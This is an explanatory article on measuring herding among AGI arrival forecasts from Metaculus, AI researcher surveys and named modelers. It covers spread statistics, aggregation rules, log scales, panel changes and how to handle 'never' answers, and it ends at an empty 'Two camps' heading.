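# The spread of AGI arrival forecasts as a measure of herding

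## What herding means and which AGI forecasts can be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. There is no generally accepted definition more precise than this, but thousands of people have forecast when AGI will arrive: AI researchers in surveys, amateur and professional forecasters on prediction websites, and a few modelers who publish estimates under their own names.

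Those dates moved earlier after 2020. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it was 2033. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates. They may all have seen the same evidence, or they may have copied one another. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts, because a thousand forecasts are more informative when each person has weighed the evidence than when they all repeat what a few others said.

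Forecasters' recent record supports the evidence explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts against events. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. People who learn that they underestimated progress ought to bring their AGI dates forward, whatever other forecasters do. This explains why the dates moved earlier, but not how close together they should end up.

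### Herding and shared evidence

*Herding* means moving a stated forecast towards other people's forecasts further than the information in them warrants. Some movement is reasonable, because other people's forecasts are themselves evidence. Suppose an employee of an AI company has watched an unreleased model at work and gives an early date. That date reflects *private information*, which one forecaster has and others lack, so an outsider can sensibly shift towards it. The outsider herds by shifting further than the employee's knowledge justifies, or by treating ten people who repeat the employee as ten more independent sources. *Shared evidence* is information that all the forecasters see, such as a model release or a published benchmark result. *Anti-herding* means exaggerating one's difference from the consensus, as when a commentator whose best guess is 2045 announces 2070 to get attention.

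An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Five people forecast AGI for 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2075. They all think everything will be ready by 2035 except for one obstacle, say getting AI systems to work reliably for weeks without help, which they expect to add 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 years. A laboratory then publishes a result that convinces each of them that four-fifths of the obstacle is gone. The delays shrink to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 years, so the dates become 2036, 2037, 2038, 2040 and 2043. The range falls from 35 years to 7, even though none of them has seen the others' forecasts.

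Five other people start from the same five dates but never read the result. They hear that a famous researcher, who has no information they lack, has forecast 2035, and each moves their own date four-fifths of the way to 2035. Their new dates are 2036, 2037, 2038, 2040 and 2043.

Nobody could tell the groups apart by their dates alone, without some further event. If the laboratory withdrew its result, the readers would return to their old dates and the copiers would keep their current ones. If the famous researcher switched to 2060, only the copiers would follow. The *no-herding benchmark* is the spread to expect if everyone updated on the evidence and nobody imitated. In this example it is 7 years, exactly the spread of the copiers' forecasts.

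The copiers' average is also less reliable. Metaculus attributes the accuracy of crowds to individuals' separate information and biases, which tend to balance out unless the whole group shares a bias. Copying is one way a whole group can come to share a bias.

### How to read a forecast of a date

A careful forecast of when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution over many dates. Metaculus asks for this on its "when" questions, where forecasters shape a curve to show how likely each date seems. Adding up the probability from the earliest date onwards gives the *cumulative curve*, which shows the chance that AGI will have arrived by any given year. The cumulative curve crosses 50% at the *median*, which is the forecaster's central date. It crosses 25% and 75% at the 25th and 75th *percentiles*, and the time between those two dates is the *interquartile range* (IQR).

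In August 2025, for example, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had its 25th percentile in November 2027, its median in July 2032 and its 75th percentile in December 2041. The IQR was about 14 years, and the *time remaining*, from the day of the forecast to the median, was about seven. The later half of the IQR was twice as long as the earlier half, and 1.4% of the probability lay beyond 2199. AGI forecasts tend to have a longer tail on the late side, because AGI could arrive at any time in the future but not before the day of the forecast.

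The width of one person's distribution measures that person's *own uncertainty*, not disagreement with others. The distance between different people's central dates is the *between-forecaster spread*, and this is where copied dates would show up. Two forecasters who both give a median of 2040 and an IQR of 2030 to 2065 are very unsure, but they agree completely. If one forecaster is certain of 2030 to within a year and another is equally certain of 2060, they have little uncertainty but disagree widely. An *aggregate distribution* combines many people's forecasts into one, so its width reflects both uncertainty and disagreement. The 14 years above come from an aggregate, and they could shrink because each forecaster had grown surer, even if no two of them had moved closer together.

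Charts of survey results show another width, the confidence band around the average forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues plotted the average forecast from each of two surveys with a 95% confidence band, and the 2023 band is visibly narrower than the 2022 one. They warn readers not to mistake this for convergence. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average however much the respondents disagree.

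### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus takes forecasts from volunteers and scores them once the outcome is known. Its two AGI questions date from 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. By October 2025 each had drawn around 1,700 or 1,800 forecasters, whom 80,000 Hours suspects of being unusually keen on AI. Forecasters can revise at any time, and the site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus hides this prediction for a while after a question opens, to keep the first answers from biasing later ones and, according to its scoring notes, so that forecasters "can't piggy-back on the work of others". That period ended long ago for the 2020 questions, so anyone who revises a forecast today can look up the consensus first.

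Metaculus staff, replying to a reader under *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, conceded that someone who always copied the community prediction would earn a high score for accuracy, and that hidden periods help only somewhat. (On AGI, this reward is distant because forecasters aren't scored until the question resolves.) Such a copier may not be herding in the strict sense, because the community prediction is usually a good forecast and deserves some deference. But the copy then enters the next aggregate as though it were a new opinion. Outsiders can do little to check how often this happens, because Metaculus publishes mostly aggregates. In *christian's Quick takes*, christian (2023) announced the site's data interface, which offered aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions.

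In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues emailed each researcher a private link and received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, which is 17% and 15% of the people they contacted. Respondents do not see one another's answers, though they may have read the previous round's results. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the three points. They have put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can calculate the between-forecaster spread directly, which the Metaculus aggregates do not allow. The anonymity makes it hard to follow one person from round to round. Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others presumably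 answered from a general impression, which they could easily have picked up from other people.

Named modelers are far fewer, and their identities, predictions and usually their reasons are public. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is the most active at present. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their dates less than three months after their previous revision, and all of them now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. They say the biggest single influence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. They were therefore responding to shared evidence, but they also work together and wrote the post together, so they could easily have influenced one another, and readers can't tell from a joint post how much they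 did. Some forecasters also appear in more than one group. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record that 80,000 Hours counts among its five groups, and he also contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Treating the two as independent opinions would count him twice.

### What each source means by AGI

These people have not been forecasting the same event. In Metaculus' 2023 text of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the *weak question*, a single unified system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

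- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences with pronouns that only common sense can sort out;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
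- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore its 24 rooms.

The question's background includes the remark that it would be nice to tighten the existing probability intervals, so the site hoped for a narrower spread from the start.

The *strong question* is much harder to satisfy. One system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions and can send text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on exam questions from dozens of academic subjects, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on another forecasting site has an older wording that also requires at least 75% in every subject. Metaculus has edited the criteria since, and such edits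 can shift the forecast dates without anyone having changed their mind about AI. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, but also too lax because it doesn't test for long projects or original scientific ideas.

The surveys use two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do any task at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people can. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when it is possible to build machines that would do any job more cheaply and to a higher standard than people would. For both, respondents are told to ignore work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Lifland and colleagues use a narrower milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which arrives roughly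 when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

Dates for such different events should not be pooled. On 30 October 2025 the page that Anthony opened showed a median of October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for strong AGI. The different definitions are enough to produce this gap of more than five and a half years. The surveys contain a far larger gap. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although machines that could do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every job (FAOL). Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that respondents reached the FAOL question after several others about particular occupations. Suppose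 four people all expect weak AGI in 2027, strong AGI in 2033, HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116. If each is asked about a different milestone and all four answers are labelled "AGI", their forecasts will appear to differ by up to 89 years.

Even forecasts of the same milestone can differ depending on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The median forecast was 17 years away among those asked for years and 34 among those asked for probabilities.

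A conditional forecast also can't be compared directly with an unconditional one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a spring 2026 survey, gives 2050 as the median expert forecast for AGI, defined as a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost of human labor. The forecast is for the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming they agree before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the probability of agreement by 2050 at 40%, and would not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. Comparing the 2050 figure with an unconditional median from Metaculus therefore makes the experts' forecast look earlier than it is.

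Pooling can also hide disagreement. If one person forecasts 2030 for the weak Metaculus question and another forecasts 2030 for the full automation of labor, the spread between them is zero, even though they have very different views of the next few years.

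## How the spread of forecasts is calculated

To measure the spread between forecasters, an analyst needs one date from each person, with everyone answering the same form of question about the same milestone. The natural choice is the median of each person's distribution, because the length of the tail doesn't affect it. The analyst then chooses between calendar years and a logarithmic scale, calculates a statistic such as the interquartile range (IQR) of the medians, and adds an interval that shows how much the result depends on who answered.

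Some forecasters supply their medians directly, including the half of AI Impacts' respondents who are asked for years. For the half asked for probabilities, the analyst finds where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The fit can be poor. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey and pointed out that the curve used in earlier analyses, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. In the worst fits he plotted, which came from people asked for years, the curve matched two points and badly missed the third. The missed point was always at 10% or 90%, never at 50%, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on medians.

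### Three measures of spread

Call the individual medians m₁ to mₙ, their average m̄ and their own median M. Analysts have three common ways to measure how far apart they are:

- Standard deviation = √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ÷ (n − 1)], the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with n − 1 in place of n to correct for using a sample.
- IQR = Q₇₅ − Q₂₅, the distance between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the medians.
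- Median absolute deviation = the median of |mᵢ − M|, the middle value when each person's distance from the central date is put in order.

The five invented forecasters from the previous section gave 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2075. Their average is 2054 and the standard deviation is 13.9 years. The quartiles are 2045 and 2060, so the IQR is 15 years. The distances from the median date of 2050 are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 25 years, so the median absolute deviation is 10 years. If the forecasters' medians formed a bell curve, the IQR would be about 1.35 times the standard deviation and exactly twice the median absolute deviation.

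Suppose the last forecaster answers 3000 instead of 2075. The standard deviation rises from 14 years to about 425, while the other two measures don't change.

A single extreme answer can make the standard deviation of a set of forecasts very large. If 99 people out of 100 say 2050 and the last says 5000, the standard deviation is 295 years, despite near-total agreement. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". Across its four groups of respondents, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell between 2040 and 2050, but the standard deviations ran from 110 to 200 years. In one group the mean was 2092 and the standard deviation was 166 years, so one standard deviation below the mean is 1926.

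The IQR and the median absolute deviation are therefore safer for AGI dates, but both miss many changes at the extremes. The earliest and latest quarters of the forecasters could all move towards the middle without changing the IQR, as long as none of them crossed a quartile.

### Spread and sampling error

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of respondents. It measures how much the average would vary if the survey were repeated with other people from the same population. As more people answer, the standard error shrinks, while the standard deviation approaches the level of disagreement in the population.

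The larger sample behind AI Impacts' 2023 chart was enough to cut the standard error by nearly half, so the chart's narrower band is not evidence that the forecasts converged. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot.

A chart's label doesn't always make clear which width the chart shows. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2019, uses "confidence interval" for two different widths in its appendix. One is the sampling error of the group's median curve. The other is the range from the date by which a milestone has a 25% chance of happening to the date by which it has a 75% chance, and this range would stay wide however many people responded.

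A measure of spread also has sampling error, which analysts usually estimate with the *bootstrap*. They draw n people at random from the n who answered, putting each back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the IQR of this new group, repeat the process thousands of times, and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Forecasting AI Progress* used 10,000 such draws for its median curve and resampled forecasters instead of single answers. Resampling forecasters is correct because several answers from one person are not independent.

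Going through all 3,125 possible draws gives the exact bootstrap interval for the five invented forecasters. It runs from 0 to 35 years, which is the full range of possible IQRs. The IQR of five people is therefore almost useless as an estimate of how much a wider population disagrees. It still describes those five people correctly, which may be all anyone wants to know about a handful of named modelers. With 500 people whose dates formed a bell curve with the same IQR of 15 years, the interval would be roughly 13.5 to 16.5 years.

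To test whether a group's forecasts have converged, the analyst should bootstrap the change in their interquartile range (IQR) between two dates. The result accounts only for random sampling error. It can't correct for selection bias when the forecasts come from a website's volunteers, who aren't a random sample of any population.

### The two parts of an aggregate's width

Often outsiders can see only an aggregate distribution, not the individual medians. The simplest aggregate averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) splits into two parts: the forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

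Let forecaster i's distribution have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ be the average of all the means. Pick one of the n forecasters at random, then draw a date X from that person's distribution. Dates drawn in this way follow the averaged distribution. The distance from the overall mean has two pieces:

X − μ = (X − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Squaring it gives (X − μᵢ)² + 2(X − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ) + (μᵢ − μ)². Now average over the dates that forecaster i considers possible. The first term becomes σᵢ². The middle term vanishes, because X − μᵢ is zero on average, and the last term is a constant. Averaging the result over all n forecasters gives:

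Variance of the aggregate = (1/n) Σσᵢ² + (1/n) Σ(μᵢ − μ)²

The variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula with a weight for each forecaster.

Suppose each of the five forecasters has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years. (Real AGI forecasts have longer tails on the late side, but bell curves make the arithmetic easy.) The average variance of the individual distributions is 15² = 225. The variance of the five means is 154. We divide by five this time because we are describing only these five people, not estimating anything about others. The two variances add up to 379, so the aggregate distribution has a standard deviation of 19.5 years.

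A year later, each forecaster's own standard deviation has dropped to 8.4 years, but nobody has moved their central date. The aggregate's variance is now 71 + 154 = 225, so its standard deviation has fallen to 15 years. An outsider would see the aggregate narrow by almost a quarter, although the five disagree exactly as much as before.

If all the others had instead copied the forecaster who said 2050, and everyone had stayed as unsure as at the start, the disagreement would be zero and the variance would be 225 + 0. The aggregate would again have a standard deviation of 15 years, so it would have narrowed by the same amount with total imitation as with none.

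When forecasters are very unsure, an aggregate reveals little about how much they agree, because most of its variance comes from their individual uncertainty. If each of the five forecasters had a standard deviation of 40 years, the aggregate's standard deviation would fall only from 41.9 years to 40 after the copying, even though they would then agree completely.

### How the aggregation rule changes the width

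One way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities people give for AGI having arrived by a certain year, such as 2050. Another is to average the years at which their cumulative curves reach a certain percentile, such as the 25th. On a chart of these curves, the first method averages vertically and the second horizontally. A third method takes the middle curve at each point instead of the average.

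*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares the vertical average, of probabilities, with the horizontal average, of quantiles (percentiles). Both have the same mean, but the horizontal average always has the lower variance. For bell curves, this is because averaging the percentiles produces another bell curve, whose centre and standard deviation are the averages of the original centres and standard deviations. The distance between the centres therefore doesn't add to the spread. Two forecasters with standard deviations of 10 years get a combined standard deviation of 10 years whether their central dates are 2 or 200 years apart.

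*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on epidemic forecasts, recommends averaging probabilities when the differences between forecasts are meaningful, and averaging percentiles when the differences resemble sampling error around one true distribution. Studying herding means measuring those differences, so averaging percentiles is unsuitable because it discards them.

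Some evidence also suggests that averaged percentiles are too narrow as forecasts. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested them on 49 expert-judgment studies and rejected their statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28. Chance alone would produce two or three rejections. In short-term epidemic forecasting, in contrast, Shandross and colleagues say that a simple average of probabilities tends to give intervals that are too wide.

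The median curve hides disagreement just as thoroughly. Taking the median vertically (of the probabilities for each year) gives the same curve as taking it horizontally (of the years for each probability), as Adamczewski observed without having a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of forecasters with steadily rising curves. The median curve reaches 50% by 2050 exactly when more than half of the individual curves do, which means that the middle forecaster's median is 2050 or earlier. The same argument works for any other percentile. The IQR of the median curve is therefore the middle forecaster's 75th percentile minus the middle forecaster's 25th percentile, where the middle forecaster may be a different person for each percentile, and it is roughly a typical forecaster's own uncertainty.

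The five forecasters show what each rule would pick up. All the figures are standard deviations in years.

| | The five central dates | Averaged probabilities | Averaged percentiles | Median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.4 | 19.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone copies the 2050 forecast | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Nobody moves, but each becomes surer | 12.4 | 15 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Only the first column separates copying from growing confidence. The last two columns don't react to the copying at all.

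A change in the aggregation rule can also look like a change of opinion. Switching from averaged probabilities to the median curve would narrow the starting aggregate from 19.5 years to 15, even if no forecast changed. Earlier analyses of AI Impacts' surveys averaged probabilities, but Adamczewski prefers the median, which gave a more concentrated distribution for all six milestones he compared. He could not sensibly average the years, because among people asked for years in 2023, the mean time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years and the median was 20. The spreads of two survey rounds are comparable only if the same rule produced both curves.

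Metaculus keeps each forecaster's latest prediction, orders these from oldest to newest, and describes the community prediction as "the median of user forecasts weighted by recency". Its *Scores FAQ* also calls this a time-weighted median. The documentation gives no separate rule for questions about dates. If the general rule applies to them as written, the published quartiles come from a weighted median curve, and the 14-year IQR for strong AGI in August 2025 mostly reflects how unsure a typical forecaster was. If the site instead averages probabilities on date questions, the IQR also reflects disagreement between forecasters. The IQR is not the distance between the early and late forecasters' central dates under either rule.

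*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the weights on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions as e^√t, where t numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest. Suppose the strong question uses the same weights, and that all of its 1,741 forecasters in August 2025 still had a prediction standing. The 56 people who had forecast most recently would then carry half of the total weight, and the latest 180 or so would carry 90%, so the aggregate would mostly reflect the opinions of a couple of hundred people.

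### Calendar years or the logarithm of time remaining

Suppose the lower and upper quartiles of a group's medians are 10 and 40 years away, and in a later survey they are 5 and 20 years away. The gap has halved, from 30 years to 15, but the upper quartile is still four times the lower one.

The better of these scales depends on what the forecasters disagree about. Two forecasters might agree on how much work remains, but one expects progress to be four times as fast as the other does. Once half the work is done, each halves their estimate of the time remaining. The gap between their forecast dates also halves, even though they disagree about speed as much as before. If instead one expects a regulatory ban to add 30 years and the other expects no ban, they disagree about a fixed number of years, and calendar time is the better scale.

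To measure proportional disagreement, the analyst replaces each median with the logarithm of its time remaining, ln(mᵢ − t), where t is the day of the forecast. On this scale the IQR is ln(T₇₅) − ln(T₂₅) = ln(T₇₅ ÷ T₂₅), where T₇₅ and T₂₅ are the quartiles of time remaining. In the example it equals ln 4, or 1.39, in both surveys, though most readers will find the plain ratio of 4 easier to follow. Taking logarithms also makes the standard deviation somewhat less sensitive to distant dates. The variance split holds on this scale as it does in calendar years.

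The logarithmic scale can mislead in the opposite direction, by making disagreement appear to grow when nobody has changed their forecast. If a group's quartiles stay at 2035 and 2065, they are 10 and 40 years away in 2025, a ratio of 4, but 5 and 35 years away in 2030, a ratio of 7. The distortion is worst when AGI seems close. Forecasts of one month and one year from now differ by a factor of 12 but by only 11 months, and the logarithm is undefined for a forecaster who thinks AGI has already arrived. The ratio is therefore a poor measure for any group whose dates are only a year or two away.

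The logarithm doesn't fully remove the effect of shared evidence either. In the previous section's example, a laboratory's result convinced five forecasters that four-fifths of the last obstacle was gone. If they made their forecasts in 2025, their quartiles went from 20 and 35 years away to 12 and 15. The calendar IQR fell from 15 years to 3, and the ratio of the quartiles fell from 1.75 to 1.25. The ratio fell because all five still expected everything else to take the same ten years. They disagreed only about the time needed for the obstacle, and the ratio of the quartiles for that time stayed at 2.5. An analyst who doesn't know the forecasters' reasoning can't separate out the shared ten years, so it is best to report the spread on both scales and to be suspicious of any convergence that appears on only one.

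The scale on which people enter their forecasts can affect their answers. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus, where some of the questions used a logarithmic scale. Forecasts on those questions tended to have long upper tails, which the forecasters may not have intended. A curve that looks symmetrical on a logarithmic scale is lopsided in ordinary units. For example, a curve centred on 10 years that extends by a factor of four each way reaches 7.5 years below the centre and 30 years above it.

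Across all the numerical mpox questions, the median of the combined forecast moved towards the truth as the deadline approached, but its 80% interval did not narrow at the same pace. One week before the deadline for Canada, the combined forecast's 10th percentile was 38 cases, even though the country had already recorded 260 and the running total could only rise. A combined forecast can evidently stay wide for reasons that have little to do with ignorance or disagreement.

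### When the forecasters change

All of this assumes that the same people forecast at both dates. If they don't, the spread can change without anyone revising a forecast.

Metaculus' documentation explains withdrawals with an example. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and Bailey withdraws after the third. The community prediction goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although none of the three changes their forecast. The range of forecasts also triples, from 20 percentage points to 60. If Cedar had been there at the start and then left, the range would have shrunk from 60 points to 20, which would have looked like convergence.

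The same thing can happen with AGI dates. Suppose the forecaster who said 2075 skips the second round of a survey, a newcomer says 2048, and the other four repeat their answers. The IQR drops from 15 years to 5. In a small group, replacing one dissenter with a moderate is enough to narrow the IQR sharply.

A fixed panel avoids this problem by comparing only the people who answered both times. The four who stayed have an IQR of 8.75 years in each round, so the measured change is correctly zero. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared its 2016 and 2019 forecasts once with a panel and once with everyone who had answered in each year. When the two comparisons disagree, the first explanation to check is a change in who answered. A panel also makes the bootstrap more precise. The analyst resamples people and keeps each person's two answers together, so lasting differences between people largely cancel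 out of the change.

Panels are smaller than the full samples, and the people who keep answering may differ from those who stop. The panel of four shows the change in disagreement correctly but understates its level, because it excludes the most extreme forecaster, who dropped out. If that person left because everyone else seemed so sure of an earlier date, social pressure has made the group more uniform, even though nobody herded in the sense of changing a stated forecast.

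An outsider can't use Metaculus's published aggregates to build a panel that tracks the same forecasters over time, and the group behind those aggregates keeps changing. Each new or revised forecast goes to the top of the recency order and moves the others down. The site also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime. This has almost no effect on the strong AGI question, which opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, because a tenth of its lifetime is nearly 18 years. A forecast from 2020 can therefore stay in the count until 2038 with almost no weight, while the published curve mostly reflects the most recent forecasts.

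## Long tails, "never" answers and two-camp distributions

The usual measures of spread can mislead even when the same people answer the same question twice, because AGI forecasts rarely form a bell curve. Some people name dates centuries away or answer "never", and the rest may fall into two separate groups.

### Why the late tail is long

The late tail is long partly because no forecast date can be earlier than the day of the forecast. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, answers could be as late as the year 5000, and late outliers raised the mean date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence to 2081, while the median was 2040.

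Forecasters' uncertainty also tends to scale with the time remaining instead of being a fixed number of years. Someone who expects AGI in 10 years, but thinks progress could be three times faster or slower, has a range of about 3 to 30 years, which extends 7 years below the middle and 20 above it. Such uncertainty produces a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time remaining follows a bell curve. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and the Metaculus aggregate has roughly this shape. In February 2025 the quartiles for *When will the first general AI system be devised* were October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038, or about 1.7, 5.1 and 13 years away. The median was 3.1 times as far off as the lower quartile, and the upper quartile was 2.6 times as far off as the median, so the two halves of the IQR were nearly equal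 on a logarithmic scale.

A lognormal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation, but the tail dominates both. If the quartiles are 3.3, 10 and 30 years away, the mean is 38 years away, later than the upper quartile, and the standard deviation is 137 years.

With a slightly heavier tail the mean doesn't exist at all. Imagine a forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year but doesn't know what that chance is. Call the yearly rate λ, and let the forecaster's beliefs about it have the density 20e^(−20λ), which averages 5% a year. For any given λ, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all values of λ gives:

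Chance of no AGI after t years = 20 ÷ (20 + t)

The median is 20 years and the quartiles are 6.7 and 60 years, which looks unremarkable. The mean is the area under this curve. Over the first c years that area is 20 × ln[(20 + c) ÷ 20], which grows without limit as c increases. For a forecast made in 2026, the area is 31 years if the analyst stops at 2100, 45 years at 2199 and 100 years at 5000, so any mean the analyst reports depends on the cut-off. This happens because there is a small probability that λ is nearly zero, in which case the wait could be almost any length.

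If every survey respondent names a year, the answers have a mean, but one person can determine it. Among AI Impacts' 2023 respondents who were asked for years, Adamczewski found a median of 70 years to a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) and a mean of about 784,000 years. In a group of a thousand, a single answer of 784 million years would be enough to produce that mean. Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample is more likely to include an even more extreme answer.

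### Cut-offs and "never"

An analyst who has to turn "never" into a number can get almost any standard deviation, depending on the number chosen. Suppose eight people give central dates of 2032, 2036, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2075 and 2150, and a ninth answers "never". The spreads below are in years.

| Treatment of the late answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | IQR | Median absolute deviation |
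|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "never" out | 2061 | 39 | 2047.5 | 25 | 12 |
| Count everything after 2100 as 2100 | 2060 | 26 | 2050 | 35 | 14 |
| Count "never" as 2199 | 2076 | 58 | 2050 | 35 | 14 |
| Count "never" as 5000 | 2388 | 980 | 2050 | 35 | 14 |
| Rank "never" last, with no date | none | none | 2050 | 35 | 14 |

Every treatment that keeps the ninth person gives the same median, IQR and median absolute deviation. Leaving that person out cuts the IQR by ten years, which makes the group look more united because its firmest sceptic is missing. The safest choice is to rank "never" after every date without assigning it a year.

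*Future progress in artificial intelligence* left "never" answers out of its averages. For the 50% date, seven of its 170 respondents chose "never". Counting those answers as the year 5000 would have raised the mean from 2081 to about 2200 and the standard deviation from 153 years to about 600, but it would have moved the median up only three or four places in the ranking. For the 90% date, 28 respondents chose "never", enough to affect the median too. The median of the named years was 2075. If the 28 "never" answers were ranked after the named years, the median would be the 60th percentile of the named years and the upper quartile would be the 90th percentile.

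Someone who gives the technology an 80% chance of ever arriving would be right to answer "never" to the 90% question, so those 28 people did not necessarily think it would never exist. The "never" answers show roughly how many people put the chance of it ever arriving below each level: two below 10%, seven below 50% and 28 below 90%.

Even ranking fails when there are enough sceptics. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* also reports a live vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The lower quartile and the median both fall in "more than 50 years" and the upper quartile is "never", so the IQR has no value in years.

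Metaculus' AGI questions have a cut-off at the end of 2199, and Metaculus collects only the total probability for all later dates. In February 2025, this was 1.7% on the strong question. Placing all of it at 2200 instead of at the median would add 3 years to the mean, while placing it at the year 12,000 would add 170. Readers can't tell which is closer to what the forecasters believed, or how much of the 1.7% means "never". On the weak question, the July 2025 capture had 1.5% beyond the cut-off, although the upper quartile was May 2030.

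Some tails may not be deliberate. An early version of Metaculus's input tool calculated the out-of-range probability from the part of a forecaster's curve that extended past the limit, and forecasters could not set it themselves. The tool also did not yet allow curves with several peaks, so they could not enter "soon or much later".

It is better to ask two questions from the start. The first is the probability p that AGI arrives before a stated cut-off, and the second is when it will arrive if it does. The analyst can then report how widely people differ on p, in percentage points, and separately how widely their conditional median dates differ, in years. To recombine the two for one person:

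Chance of AGI by year t = p × chance of AGI by year t, given that it arrives before the cut-off

Dividing an unconditional percentile by p gives the matching percentile of the conditional distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute used this form, and its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050 and conditional quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Someone who held all these views would have a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Their unconditional upper quartile would be the 94th percentile of the conditional dates (75 ÷ 80), well after 2065, so the conditional IQR of 26 years very probably understates how unsure they are.

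The conditional dates are misleading without p. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, a 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 40% chance of not arriving before 2100. The conditional median is after 2050. The forecaster then becomes more sceptical and cuts the chance for 2050 to 2100 to 10%. AGI now has a 30% chance of arriving before 2100, and two-thirds of that chance is before 2050, so the conditional median moves to before 2050. If several late forecasters lost confidence in this way, their conditional dates could move towards those of the optimists even though the two sides disagreed more than before.

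Another option is to compare people's probabilities for a fixed year, which handles "never" without special treatment. Adamczewski recommends this kind of summary for the AI Impacts data. Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, he found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation at between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. But probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so people will always appear to agree about a year that nearly everyone considers too early.

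### Two camps

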